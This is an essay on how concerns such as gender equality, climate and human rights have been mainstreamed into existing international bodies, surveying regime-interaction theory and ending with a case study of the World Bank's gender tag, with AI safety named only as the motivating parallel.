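# Mainstreaming a Cross-Cutting Concern into Existing International Bodies: Gender, Climate and Human Rights, and What the Record Suggests for AI Safety

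## What it means to mainstream a concern into an international body

Most international organisations deal with one subject. The World Health Organization (WHO) covers health, the International Maritime Organization shipping and the World Trade Organization (WTO) trade between countries. Equality between women and men, climate change and human rights affect all three subjects, and no single body can look after them everywhere. Mainstreaming means making such a concern part of the ordinary work of bodies that governments set up for another purpose. Governments, campaigners and officials have attempted it since the 1980s, with mixed results, in development banks, trade agreements, telecommunications agencies and shipping rules. AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, is a similar concern, and governments face the same choice between working through existing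 bodies and writing a new treaty.

### Regimes, mandates and secretariats

Scholars use "regime" for the rules, organisations and habits through which states govern one issue. The trade regime includes the WTO's agreements, its staff in Geneva and the expectation, not always met, that a government will bring a grievance to the WTO before it retaliates. A sectoral body is an organisation responsible for one field. Its mandate is what its founding text and its members authorise it to do. Its secretariat is its permanent staff, as distinct from the member states that vote.

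The members of an international body can vote to take up a concern that its staff consider outside its mandate. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, decided to ask the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. WHO's Legal Counsel had repeatedly told the delegates that the organisation was not competent to ask this. The International Court of Justice (1996) agreed and declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer.

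The judges began with WHO's constitution, which they read in the light of its purpose and its members' later practice. They held that the functions it lists let WHO deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and take preventive measures. Those functions did not cover whether using the weapons was legal, because the injuries would be the same whether or not the use was lawful. Unlike states, which can take up any subject, international organisations have limited powers, given to them by their members to pursue particular common interests. The Court called this the "principle of speciality". An organisation also has implied powers, which its founding text does not state but which it needs to do its job. The judges did not think WHO needed the power to address the legality of nuclear weapons.

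A concern can enter a sectoral body only through that body's own subject, and how far that subject extends is arguable. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting from the *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, objected that a country under nuclear attack would have only WHO to turn to for medical help, and that prevention is part of any health authority's work. The majority feared that an agency could then claim any subject by showing that it affected the agency's objectives. This reasoning is awkward for a cross-cutting concern, because the case for mainstreaming it rests on its wide effects. Members can extend a mandate through practice, but the Court looked for practice that showed agreement among them, and it did not accept one resolution, passed "not without opposition", as enough.

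Lawsuits of this sort are rare. A more common problem is that no one takes responsibility for the subject. In the European Community of the 1980s, a small circle of environment ministers, parliamentarians and officials in the European Commission (the Community's executive) produced a growing body of environmental law largely by themselves. Pollack and Hafner-Burton (2010), in *Mainstreaming international governance*, point out that this isolation was partly helpful, since officials from other fields were not there to weaken the rules. It also left the environmental officials with little influence over agriculture, transport and energy, all of which had major effects on the environment. Officials in a sectoral department have their own goals and training, and may see an outside concern as irrelevant or as a hindrance.

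### The 1997 definition and its relatives

Development aid had run into a similar difficulty with programmes for women. During the UN Decade for Women (1976–85), aid agencies opened offices and programmes for "women in development". *Mainstreaming Gender in Global Governance* (Hafner-Burton and Pollack, 2002) describes how these often led to narrow projects on child health and maternity, while the vast majority of ordinary projects did not change. Advocates wanted to move women's concerns out of what they saw as a ghetto. The 1985 world conference on women in Nairobi called for women's participation in mainstream programmes, and the 1995 Beijing conference made this a formal goal for governments and the UN.

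Two years after Beijing, the UN Economic and Social Council defined mainstreaming in its *Agreed conclusions 1997/2* (1997) as a process of "assessing the implications for women and men" of whatever a body plans to do, in any field and at any level. The Council also described it as a strategy for making the concerns of both sexes an integral part of how policies are designed, carried out and evaluated, with gender equality as the ultimate goal. The General Assembly endorsed the text that December (United Nations, 1998).

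The definition joins two tasks, one much larger than the other. An official can assess implications by adding a page to a file, but making the concern integral to a design requires being ready to change the design. The Council seems to have seen the risk that officials would do only the easier task, because it asked UN bodies for binding internal directives "rather than discretionary guidelines", accountability of senior managers and, if necessary, additional money. It also said that mainstreaming does not replace targeted programmes for women or specialist gender units. Advocates disagreed about how much should change. Hafner-Burton and Pollack distinguish an "integrationist" version, which adds a gender perspective to policies without changing their aims, from an "agenda-setting" version, which opens the aims to revision. They judge that international organisations have generally adopted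 the integrationist version.

In 1997 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called on all UN entities to mainstream human rights as well. According to the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (1997), the High Commissioner would take part in all the executive committees that steered the Secretariat's work, and human rights would enter the UN's other activities "in conformity with existing mandates". That condition kept the speciality principle intact but left the human rights office with little leverage. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the human rights office had made most of its own management reforms but had no authority to make any outside the Secretariat.

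Each agency tended to interpret the instruction to mainstream human rights in its own way. In 2003, several agencies met and agreed on a common interpretation, set out in the United Nations' *The Human Rights Based Approach to Development Cooperation* (2003). Under it, all programme activities should aim to contribute directly to human rights, and an incidental contribution is not necessarily enough. Annan, about to leave office, said he was "not sure how far I have succeeded", according to UN News' *Annan says UN has often failed to deliver*.

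Much of the push to mainstream climate came from the host bodies themselves. Williams's *Ahead of COP21, development groups put climate at the heart* describes how the multilateral development banks and a club of national and regional development lenders drafted a set of principles before the Paris climate conference. IISD (2015) reported that 26 financial institutions signed up to them on 7 December 2015. The signatories undertook to adopt climate strategies, manage climate risks, promote "climate smart" objectives, improve their climate performance over time and report on what they did. Climate Policy Initiative's *Mainstreaming Climate Action Within Financial Institutions* (2016) describes the principles as voluntary, non-binding and "not prescriptive". The principles later had 53 supporting institutions, according to their website, Mainstreaming Climate Action.

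Mainstreaming drew on environmental policy as well as gender work. The European Commission asked for environmental concerns to become part of farming, energy and transport policy as early as 1983, and gender specialists borrowed impact assessment, one of their main tools, from environmental policy.

### Six ways in

Advocates have used six main tools to bring a concern into a host body, the existing organisation that is supposed to take it on.

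- A clause in the founding text, or a resolution of the members. The European Community's 1987 treaty reform made environmental protection requirements "a component of the Community's other policies", and the Maastricht Treaty hardened this to "must be integrated".
- A spending target with a marker, which is a label that staff put on a project to show that it serves the concern. The World Bank sets a share of its lending as a climate target and labels projects in order to count towards it.
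- A safeguard, meaning a rule that a project must meet before or during funding to prevent harm, with a panel to hear complaints. People who believe that a World Bank project harmed them because the Bank broke its own rules can go to its Inspection Panel.
- A technical standard. The International Maritime Organization sets minimum energy efficiency for the design of new ships.
- A condition on market access. The European Union offers lower tariffs to some developing countries if they ratify and apply a list of human rights, labour and environmental conventions.
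- A dedicated unit. The UN Development Programme, which had over 5,000 staff by about 2000, gave the job of bringing women into its planning to a division of three people.

Only some of these tools are binding. Pollack and Hafner-Burton think success depends largely on whether they are, and test this on two programmes inside the European Commission. To get gender into policy, the Commission relied on networks of officials, manuals and mostly voluntary training. In 2007, 17 of its 41 departments and services listed no gender activities, and the employment department alone accounted for 40 of the 91 activities. To get more women into its own senior posts, the Commission had used similar non-binding methods since the late 1980s, with meagre results. From 2004 it set numerical targets, required every department to report, named the best and worst performers, and imposed binding recruitment targets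 on those far behind. In 2007 it met or beat its targets in all three staff categories for the first time, and women took 35.1% of senior management appointments.

This is good evidence that Commission officials respond to targets, but weaker evidence about mainstreaming in general, because appointments are easy to count and the Commission controls them. Neither is true of energy policy, for example. Many World Bank officials hold the contrary view that rules and sanctions alone produce superficial compliance, and that slow persuasion lasts longer. Pollack and Hafner-Burton grant that persuasion may work in the long run, but they doubt that an occasional training session can overcome a department's mission and professional habits formed over a career.

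### Output, outcome and impact

Whether a tool has worked depends on whether one measures its output, outcome or impact. Output is the rules and documents a body produces, outcome is the change in behaviour, and impact is the change in the problem itself.

Suppose a development bank approves 100 projects in a year. Its board has adopted a gender policy, and staff attach the gender marker to 90 of the projects. In 3 of those 90, the policy led somebody to change the design, for example by adding a stop on a planned bus route at a market where most of the traders are women. The policy and the 90 markers are outputs, and the 3 changed designs are outcomes. The bank can truthfully announce that 90% of its projects serve gender equality, even though its policy changed only 3% of them. Impact is whether the traders end up with shorter journeys or higher earnings, which neither number measures.

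The other 87 labels may be honest, since a project such as a girls' school would have earned one without any policy. The marker records that a project is relevant to the concern. To learn whether the policy changed anything, one has to know what the project would have looked like without it. The 10 unlabelled projects also matter, because a single badly planned dam among them could harm women more than three better bus routes help them.

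In the late 1990s the World Bank and the UN Development Programme started to publish the percentage of their projects that took gender into account. According to Hafner-Burton and Pollack, critics replied that agencies tend to count any programme that mentions women. The World Bank's current marker, the gender tag, has raised the same doubt. A concern is diluted when more projects mention it but no more of them change their design because of it. The scholar Maria Stratigaki criticised the European Union's version of gender mainstreaming more harshly, arguing that its vague new mandate drew money and attention away from gender policies that had been working.

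Impact matters most, but it is also the hardest of these to attribute to an organisation. A government may undo what a host body has done, or make up for what it failed to do. For this reason Pollack and Hafner-Burton (who use "outcome" for what others call impact) measure the policies that departments produce rather than their effects on the ground. Most evidence on mainstreaming also stops at policies or at an earlier stage.

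### The treaty alternative and four questions

A concern can also have a treaty of its own. States can then write obligations specifically for it and set up a body whose staff work on nothing else. They first have to agree on a text, however, and it binds only those that join. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two covenants that turned it into binding law did not enter into force until 1976, as Charlesworth, Merry and colleagues recount in *International Organisations and the Technologies of Governance*. An existing body already has members, staff, money and procedures, but a concern mainstreamed into it has to fit within a mandate written for another purpose and depends on officials hired for other work.

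In practice, mainstreaming has been used alongside global treaties. Human rights, women's rights and climate all had such treaties before the UN and the banks mainstreamed them in earnest, so officials in a host body could at least point to something that states had already accepted. For AI safety, mainstreaming would at first have to substitute for a global treaty, which is harder.

Attempts at mainstreaming can be compared by asking who asked for the change, which tool they used, what changed in output, outcome and impact, each counted separately, and what happened when a powerful member objected. On the first question, women's networks and a few donor governments, including Canada, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, pressed the UN Development Programme on gender, whereas the banks drafted the climate principles for themselves. Theories of regime interaction, the effect of one regime's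 rules or work on another, offer predictions about some of the answers.

The question about powerful members is the easiest to overlook, because an objection often leaves no trace in the documents. Delegations in many intergovernmental bodies have equal formal power, but Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that a handful of countries in the Global North dominate, though they concede that robust research on how norms get made is limited. Pollack and Hafner-Burton draw attention to states' choice of institutional framework, since some frameworks are much less likely than others to change what officials do. A government that dislikes a concern can vote for the resolution and still limit its effect by making sure the tool is voluntary.

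## What scholars of regime interaction predict

Theories of how international regimes affect one another have implications for mainstreaming, because a concern that enters a host body brings another regime's rules and supporters with it. Few of the scholars behind these theories set out to explain mainstreaming. Lawyers wanted to know what a judge should do when two treaties conflict, and political scientists wanted to know why governments keep creating bodies whose work overlaps. Even so, several of the implications are specific enough that a case could contradict them.

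### Reading one treaty in the light of another

Governments negotiated trade law, human rights law and environmental law separately, and each field developed its own institutions, experts and priorities. Lawyers call this division fragmentation. In 2002 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set up a study group on it, later chaired by Martti Koskenniemi. In its conclusions, *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), the group treated fragmentation as a natural result of states pursuing different aims. It thought lawyers could manage most of the conflicts with techniques they already had.

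One of these techniques rests on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties. The article requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider other relevant international law that applies between "the parties". The Commission calls the aim of this rule "systemic integration". Suppose a treaty on river shipping requires its members to keep the river safe, and the same states later join a treaty on water pollution. A tribunal deciding whether a toxic discharge makes the river unsafe should consult the pollution treaty. A concern can therefore enter a host body's rules without any vote in that body, if the rules contain a word broad enough to cover it.

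The technique can reconcile vague rules but not incompatible ones. A later treaty normally prevails over an earlier one within the same regime, but the study group found no such presumption between regimes and could only ask states to accommodate both treaties as far as possible. A state that cannot obey both risks being responsible for breaking one of them. The group also left aside which institution should decide, because it thought the institutions could best settle this themselves. Which institution should decide is often the main question for mainstreaming, as it was when the World Health Organization asked about nuclear weapons. According to a United Nations record of the debate on the conclusions, one speaker wanted governments to stay alert to the institutional problems anyway.

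Lawyers also disagree about who "the parties" are. A WTO panel, ruling on genetically modified products, took the phrase to mean every party to the treaty being interpreted. On that reading the WTO could hardly ever consult an outside treaty, since some member will usually not have joined it. Young (2015), in *Fragmentation, regime interaction and sovereignty*, points out that the panel's reading is not the mainstream view and that it gives states that decline to join treaties a veto over the development of the law. The WTO's Appellate Body had consulted environmental law in a dispute over shrimp without insisting on identical membership. The International Law Commission also takes a looser position than the panel. It considers an outside treaty especially relevant when the parties are shared, but accepts that an outside treaty may also help to show what the parties understood a term to mean.

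### Choosing among overlapping bodies

Most disagreements between regimes never reach a tribunal. Governments negotiate over them, and can often choose where to do so. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for several partially overlapping regimes that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. Its example is the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genes. For most of history anyone could take a seed sample from another country and breed from it. By the late 1990s states owned the wild plants on their territory, and firms could obtain patents or similar rights over improved varieties. This change came from several sources rather than a single negotiation: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the WTO's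 agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

Raustiala and Victor offer four conjectures about regime complexes. Existing rules constrain every new negotiation. Governments look for the body most favourable to them. Legal inconsistencies build up where two regimes meet. Governments often resolve these inconsistencies by trying out solutions in practice and changing the rules afterwards.

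The seed story involves a good deal of forum shopping. Developing countries dominated the FAO, which was open to all states, and in 1983 it declared all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade talks that led to the WTO, where it could link intellectual property to the market access that developing countries wanted. Those countries then wrote the sharing of benefits from genetic resources into the Convention on Biological Diversity, which they could influence more easily. The lawyer Laurence Helfer calls such moves "regime shifting". Weaker states can make them as well as strong ones, though in this case the United States used its market power to transform the rules, even if it did not get everything it wanted.

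The Convention and the WTO had broadly the same members, but their rules diverged. Environment ministries negotiated the Convention and trade ministries negotiated the WTO's rules, so the same governments took different positions in each. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone planning to mainstream a concern. A government's vote for human rights in a human rights body is weak evidence of what its finance ministry will do at a development bank.

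Governments can also create a clash on purpose, by writing a rule that contradicts another regime's rule to force a renegotiation. Raustiala and Victor call this "strategic inconsistency." More often, negotiators facing a deadline adopt vague language and postpone the difficulty. The gene banks had to deal with the consequences, because their open collections did not fit the Biological Diversity Convention's principle that states own their genetic resources. The banks first tried to ignore the new rules, or to separate the samples collected before 1992 from later ones. Separation proved unworkable because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains. In 2002 governments agreed on a new treaty, which returned 35 food crops and 29 feed crops to a common pool.

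All this comes from one subject, which Raustiala and Victor consider unusually intricate, and they present their conjectures as ideas to explore, not a finished theory. The case shows that forum shopping happens and how it works, but it cannot show how common it is.

### Many small regimes or one treaty

The political scientist Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010). They expect a comprehensive regime only when nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a wide field, and on climate these actors do not. The countries that act first build partial institutions to suit themselves and are then reluctant to change them.

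Keohane and Victor think this has advantages. Separate regimes can suit different problems and coalitions, and can change at different speeds. A single regime is a monopoly, and its faults are hard to repair. Studies had suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits issued under the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for investment in developing countries did not represent genuine cuts in emissions, and the UN climate process found it very difficult to fix the scheme. For years that process had no agreed voting rules, because adopting them required unanimity and the oil exporters refused. Meanwhile the World Bank had begun to bring climate into its main lending. Keohane and Victor call this "perhaps most important" among the Bank's efforts on climate, since it gave leverage over money for farming, power plants and infrastructure. They are describing what mainstreaming might achieve, because there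 was little to measure when they wrote.

They grant that an ideal comprehensive treaty would be better. Their objection is to comparing actual regime complexes with treaties that no one can negotiate. They also list what can go wrong when the pieces do not fit: gridlock, more points at which someone can block a decision, and a "race to the bottom" as states shop for the weakest rules. To tell a good complex from a bad one they propose six criteria:

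- coherence, meaning that its parts support one another;
- accountability to states, campaigners and the public;
- effectiveness, which requires suitable rules as well as compliance;
- determinacy, or rules clear enough to plan by;
- sustainability, meaning that only a large shock would upset it;
- epistemic quality, which includes consistency with scientific knowledge and the capacity to revise rules.

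The climate regimes of 1997 to 2008, which Kyoto dominated, did badly on all six of these criteria. This is a judgement, made without a scoring method that another researcher could repeat. It also leaves open how well a complex without a weak treaty at its centre would perform. In the published version, Keohane and Victor (2011) saw little reason to expect the emerging complex to cut emissions fast enough to hold warming to two degrees. So a set of small regimes can be better than any treaty that states would sign and still fail to solve the problem.

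### Four ways in which one body affects another

Gehring and Oberthür (2009), in *The causal mechanisms of interaction between international institutions*, separate four routes by which events in one body change another: knowledge, commitments, behaviour, and links between the problems themselves. Neither legal interpretation nor the theory of regime complexes explains this process in detail. Many of the examples come from their earlier chapter in *Interplay* (Gehring and Oberthür 2008).

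The members of one body can learn from another. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol used the compliance system of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a model. A body can also ask another for help. At the request of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, the World Customs Organization adapted its customs codes, which made the convention's trade restrictions easier to enforce. Gehring and Oberthür argue that such a request usually succeeds only if it helps, or at least does not harm, the body that receives it, since members will not damage their own institution for an outsider. Much mainstreaming relies on this route, through guidelines, training and requests for cooperation, so the same limit should apply.

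When a state belongs to two bodies, a commitment it makes in one changes what it is willing to accept in the other. WTO members have promised not to discriminate against imports, which makes it harder for them to put trade sanctions into environmental treaties. For this to happen, the two bodies must overlap at least partly in both membership and subject. The result depends on whether they share an aim. Where they do, both can benefit, as when political promises that ministers made at the North Sea conferences became binding law under the treaty that protects the North-East Atlantic. Where the aims differ, Gehring and Oberthür expect each body to disrupt the other until states work out some way to divide the subject between them.

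The remaining routes need no decision by the affected body. The Montreal Protocol made the Kyoto Protocol's task harder by changing the behaviour of firms, which used more of certain fluorinated gases that do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. It also helped the climate through a purely physical link, because the chlorofluorocarbons it phased out both destroy ozone and trap heat.

Knowledge and commitments change the affected body's output, behavioural effects appear as outcomes, and physical links appear only as impact. Advocates of mainstreaming work mostly with knowledge and commitments. But a host body can greatly help or harm a concern it has never discussed, and the problem may improve for reasons unrelated to any mainstreaming policy.

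Gehring and Oberthür tested their expectations on 163 cases of interaction that bear on the environment. Most cases produced synergy, and only about a quarter led to clear disruption, usually as an unintended side effect. In about 30% of the cases, states benefited from the interaction but did nothing to build on it. They conclude that earlier research overstated how often conflicts occur because it concentrated on politically prominent ones.

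The finding shows that regimes do not mostly collide, but it is less encouraging for mainstreaming than it looks. Many of the cases pair environmental institutions with similar goals. Mainstreaming typically brings a concern into a body with other purposes, and Gehring and Oberthür find that conflict is a severe problem particularly between environmental and non-environmental regimes. Counting cases also gives a minor problem the same weight as a serious one. Using a dataset of policy documents from international organisations, Pratt (2015) found that organisations coordinate their rules to limit the damage from overlap, including duplicated work and firms or states exploiting legal inconsistencies. But coordinated rules are an output rather than an outcome, and they can be weak.

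### Joining issues or keeping them apart

Whether two bodies help or harm each other may also affect whether states combine them. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, start from the fact that governments disagree about which issues matter. A spillover is positive when cooperation on one issue helps with another, and negative when it gets in the way. Johnson and Urpelainen argue that only negative spillovers push states to integrate regimes, whereas scholars had commonly assumed that both kinds do.

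In the ozone example, when phasing out one chemical also slows climate change, governments that care about the climate benefit without asking for anything, so they have little reason to take on the work of a joint negotiation. When the phase-out makes firms switch to a gas that warms the climate, those governments can protect their interest only by bargaining over both problems at once.

Applied to mainstreaming, this theory is in tension with Gehring and Oberthür's. For example, a development bank that lends for coal power hinders climate policy, so Johnson and Urpelainen's argument suggests that governments will want climate on its agenda. But a climate rule would cost the bank some of its business, so Gehring and Oberthür's argument suggests that a mere request to adopt one will fail. Both may be right if members insist on the rule. Mainstreaming would then depend most on pressure from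 members in the bodies where it is most needed. Johnson and Urpelainen, however, write about merging regimes, which is a larger step than adding a policy or a unit to an existing one.

### Whose terms prevail

A concern may also change as it enters a body. Zelli, Gupta and van Asselt (2013), in *Institutional Interactions at the Crossroads of Trade and Environment*, studied climate measures that affect trade, the use of forests to absorb carbon, and trade in genetically modified organisms. They found that all three were dominated by the norms of what they call "liberal environmentalism", the view that markets and economic efficiency are the way to protect the environment. Since the Kyoto summit, even negotiators from the European Union, who had once proposed binding policies, have increasingly avoided proposing climate measures that restrict trade, partly for fear of a challenge at the WTO.

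Gehring and Oberthür read the relationship between trade and the environment more hopefully. More than twenty environmental treaties contain trade measures, and when they wrote in 2008 no dispute over such a treaty had come before the WTO's judges. They see a division of labour developing between the two regimes. But the lack of disputes fits both accounts. Members of the two regimes may have learned to respect each other's rules, or environmental negotiators may be avoiding anything the WTO might reject. We would need to know which measures negotiators considered and dropped to tell which explanation is right.

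Both groups of scholars also studied the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on the safety of trade in genetically modified organisms that overlaps with WTO rules on food and plant safety. Oberthür and Gehring, in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, found that the WTO had the advantage of existing first, and that the two then moved towards dividing the field between them. Zelli and colleagues stress that the negotiators worded the protocol's provisions on precaution narrowly, and that major exporters, including the United States, never ratified it, which makes it hard to invoke against them. Zelli and colleagues concede that explaining these results requires looking at power and interests as well as norms.

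Power can also work in a concern's favour. Keohane and Victor cite the international rules against oil pollution from ships. Compliance rose sharply once the states that controlled major ports could shut out ships that broke the rules, because shipowners needed access to those ports.

### Who agreed to it

If powerful members are unwilling to act, an organisation's staff may try to do so without them. Young describes how secretariats share data, sign agreements with one another and help to draft rules, sometimes without clear consent from member states. The CITES secretariat worked with the FAO on scientific data about threatened marine species, which led to a formal memorandum. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility has built up forest governance with governments and private bodies, although there is no global forest convention.

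Young warns that cooperation among experts may look like a rational solution to a global problem when it merely advances the agenda of one regime. Koskenniemi went further in 2010 and described human rights mainstreaming itself as a strategy for institutional power. If he is right, host bodies should gain new units, posts and reporting duties well before their decisions change, and in some cases their decisions should never change. Young would accept interaction without unanimous consent as long as it is transparent, accountable and open to scrutiny from other regimes. She thinks requiring every state to agree would protect the sovereignty of some states at the expense of others.

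Some scholars welcome the independence that worries Young. In *Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change*, Abbott proposes "orchestration", in which an organisation or other promoter of a cause uses incentives to recruit, support and steer bodies outside government. He expects this to bypass reluctant governments and put pressure on them. Orchestration suits tasks that firms, cities or campaigners can carry out themselves, but it is less obvious how it could change a tariff or the conditions of a loan, which need the members' approval.

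### Six predictions

These arguments lead to six predictions about mainstreaming. Most extend a theory beyond the subject for which its authors devised it.

1. Fit with the host's purpose. A host body will act on a concern when this helps its existing work or costs it little. Gehring and Oberthür make this prediction themselves for requests between institutions, and its extension to mainstreaming in general is an inference. A host that gave up a significant part of its core business for the concern, without pressure from its members, would contradict it.

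2. Spillovers. Governments will formally join a concern to a host whose work harms it, and will leave the two apart where the host already helps. This is Johnson and Urpelainen's own prediction for whole regimes, and an inference for smaller steps such as a clause or a safeguard. Evidence against it would be a series of mergers in which each side was already benefiting from the other.

3. Overlapping membership. Commitments made elsewhere will influence a host only if its members have accepted them. Gehring and Oberthür state that some overlap is necessary. It is an inference, which the Cartagena Protocol supports, that the influence will be weakest where the most important members have stayed out. A host that enforced a standard against a major member that had rejected it would count strongly against this.

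4. Forum shopping. Governments that dislike the result in one body will take the matter to another that suits them better, and the rules of the two will then diverge. Raustiala and Victor predicted the search for a favourable forum and found the divergence in their case. The prediction fails if the losing side usually stays and accepts the result although it has somewhere else to go.

5. The secretariat's role. Staff can put a concern on the agenda, spread information and produce voluntary tools, but binding rules will need the active support of members. This is an inference from Young, Abbott and the limits that the International Court of Justice placed on the World Health Organization. A binding rule that staff obtained against the wishes of most members would refute it, and so would a record in which the staff's efforts made no difference.

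6. Dependence on powerful members. Where a powerful member objects, the host will adopt a voluntary tool, a vague one or none, and where such members want a rule and control something that others need, the rule will be enforced. This is an inference from Keohane and Victor and from Zelli and colleagues. In bodies that decide by consensus, a few determined smaller states may be able to block a rule as well, as the oil exporters did. The clearest counterexample would be a binding rule that a host adopted and enforced over the sustained objection of its most powerful member.

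## Gender equality at the World Bank

The World Bank lends to the governments of developing countries, and its sister organisation, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), invests in private firms and advises them. Governments founded both to promote economic development, and gender equality became a concern later. The best evidence on how they have addressed it is *An Evaluation of World Bank and International Finance Corporation Engagement* (2024) by the Independent Evaluation Group, a unit of the Bank that answers to its board instead of its managers. The group scored twelve years of projects to measure how much attention to gender had grown and how thorough it was.

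### The growth argument

The Bank appointed its first adviser on women in development in 1977, during the UN Decade for Women. It adopted a formal policy on gender in 1994 and a mainstreaming strategy in 2001, as Schalatek recounts in *Implementing Gender Equality at the World Bank*. From 2007 to 2010 the Bank worked mainly through an action plan called *Gender Equality as Smart Economics*. In it, the Bank made the business case that women are entrepreneurs, workers and customers, so an economy that shuts them out produces less than it could. The Bank still makes this argument. When it announced *Women, Business and the Law 2026* (2026), it cited estimates that removing barriers to women's economic participation could raise global output by 15–20%.

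The argument suited the economists and loan managers whom advocates had to win over, because growth was already part of their job. Gehring and Oberthür's work predicts this fit with the host organization's purpose.

In December 2015 the Bank published a strategy for its fiscal years 2016 to 2023, whose title linked gender equality to "poverty reduction and inclusive growth". Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank releases new gender strategy* (2016), from a British group that monitors the Bank, describes the approach as country-driven. Staff would set objectives with each government rather than globally. They also wanted to "move beyond mainstreaming" by identifying specific gaps between women and men, acting on them and monitoring the results. The gender tag was supposed to make the Bank's work more selective.

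### How a project earns the tag

The Bank introduced the gender tag in fiscal year 2017. Staff assess a project just after the board approves it, using the project team's planning document. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, that document must link analysis, actions and indicators in one logical chain.

1. Analysis. The team finds that women hold 5% of the technical jobs at the power company, because the training colleges recruit mainly from boys' schools.
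2. Action. Part of the loan pays for scholarships and for recruitment at girls' schools.
3. Indicator. The company reports women's share of technical jobs every year, starting from 5% and aiming for 15%.

A much weaker plan might also qualify for the tag. The team could observe that women know less than men about how to apply for a connection, plan a few information meetings and count the women who attend. A project either has the tag or doesn't, so the two projects would look the same in the Bank's statistics. The UN's gender marker runs from 0 to 3 and the one used by the main donor governments from 0 to 2, so an agency can record whether gender equality is a project's main purpose or a lesser one. Staff have to judge how much is enough under any of these systems, but a yes-or-no label hides more of that judgement.

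### Scoring 3,836 projects

The evaluators could not use the tag to measure progress because they were also evaluating the tag. Instead, they wrote an algorithm that scores each project from 0 to 100. For a World Bank project, the score is a weighted sum of nine attributes, such as gender-related words in the documents and whether gender is one of the project's official themes. Reviewers classified a sample of projects by hand, and the evaluators chose the weights that reproduced those classifications with the fewest errors. They then scored all 3,836 lending projects that the Bank approved in fiscal years 2012 to 2023.

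Attention to gender in World Bank projects increased a great deal between 2012 and 2023, but the most ambitious projects remained rare. A project scoring 20 or 25 typically tracks the percentage of its beneficiaries who are female, and may consult or train women. Projects at the top of the scale have gender equality as a stated objective or devote a whole component to it. The share of projects scoring 20 or 25 rose from 5% to 27%, and the share scoring 30 or 35 rose from 5% to 25%, but the share scoring above 55 rose only from 2% to 3%.

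The Independent Evaluation Group also reports in its overview that the share of projects scoring above 15, its usual threshold for calling a project "gender relevant", rose from 44% to 93%. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The overview puts the share above 25 at 39% in 2023, so 54% of projects would have to have scored 20 or 25, twice the reported share. The figures for the separate score bands leave out loans that support a government's general budget, but only about 40% of those loans were gender relevant in fiscal 2022, so leaving them out cannot explain the difference. Most likely, 44% and 93% are the shares scoring above zero. In that case about two-thirds of the Bank's projects were gender relevant in 2023, which is still a large increase.

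The increase reached parts of the Bank that had done little on gender before. Until the 2016–23 strategy, only the departments for health, education and similar fields had a large share of gender-relevant projects. The evaluators read the project portfolios of eight countries by hand and found the most remarkable improvement in Tanzania, where the share of the Bank's lending projects that were gender relevant rose from 23% to 70%. None of the four infrastructure projects there was gender relevant in the earlier period, compared with three of seven in the later one. The evaluators had chosen the eight countries partly because they expected to find good practice, so Tanzania's improvement shows what the Bank can do but is not evidence of its usual performance.

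### Why the tag became easier to earn

The Bank first aimed to tag 55% of its projects as designed to close gender gaps. In fiscal 2019, 65% of new operations were designed to do so, according to managers' reply to the Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Group Gender Strategy Mid-Term Review*. Several of the Bank's regional departments then set themselves higher targets than the official one. The Middle East and North Africa department aimed for 65% by 2020 and 70% by 2023, and others aimed higher, in some cases informally for 100%. Most people the Independent Evaluation Group interviewed thought that the money and staff available to help project teams did not match these targets.

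A manager who must have a certain percentage of projects tagged for gender earns as much credit for one that barely qualifies as for one that sets out to change how a country treats its girls. The easiest way to raise the percentage is to add a small gender element to a project that has little to do with gender. Many of the Bank's gender specialists complained about the time they spent on extra loans for older projects that had never had the tag, which they called "untaggable". Staff could reach such targets only by accepting projects with weaker and weaker gender elements.

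The scores support this. At first the share of projects with the tag matched the share scoring above 15, and by 2023 it matched the share scoring above zero. Two percentages can match without covering the same projects, but once almost every project has the tag, low-scoring projects must have it too.

Critics of markers had warned of this dilution since the 1990s, though the Bank's projects did not get worse. The minimum standard rose, and the share of very ambitious projects stayed about the same. But an outsider can now learn almost nothing about a project from its tag. The Bank also ended up with the unselective mainstreaming that its strategy was supposed to replace. One of its gender experts told the evaluators that "we are only ensuring that everyone is doing the bare minimum".

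The IFC's advisory service uses a similar label, the gender flag, but its target in fiscal 2016 was only 30% of projects, and managers pressed less hard to meet it. Between 2012 and 2023 the share of its projects scoring above 55 rose from 2% to 23%, while more than a third still scored zero. The service addressed gender in depth in some projects and not at all in others. The lower target probably helped, but it can't be the only cause, because in 2016 the IFC also gave its gender unit a larger role and, in some regions, added gender experts.

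### Help with the plan, less with the project

Staff earn the gender tag for what a project plans to do, and the project keeps the tag even if the plan fails. In the evaluators' staff survey, 90% of respondents had received help with gender at the design stage, but only 17% had received any during implementation. More than half had never had training on gender, although most of them worked on gender-relevant projects. The specialists who could have helped during implementation were busy with tagging. The Independent Evaluation Group describes a direct trade-off between the two tasks, which became sharper as some regions in effect required the tag on every project.

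How well a project is carried out can matter as much as its design. A training course in psychological skills raised the profits of women entrepreneurs in Togo by 40%. When trainers repeated it in Ethiopia, the effect on businesses was mixed, apparently because the quality of teaching differed. Some projects the evaluators studied were poorly designed but achieved good results because staff brought in expertise along the way.

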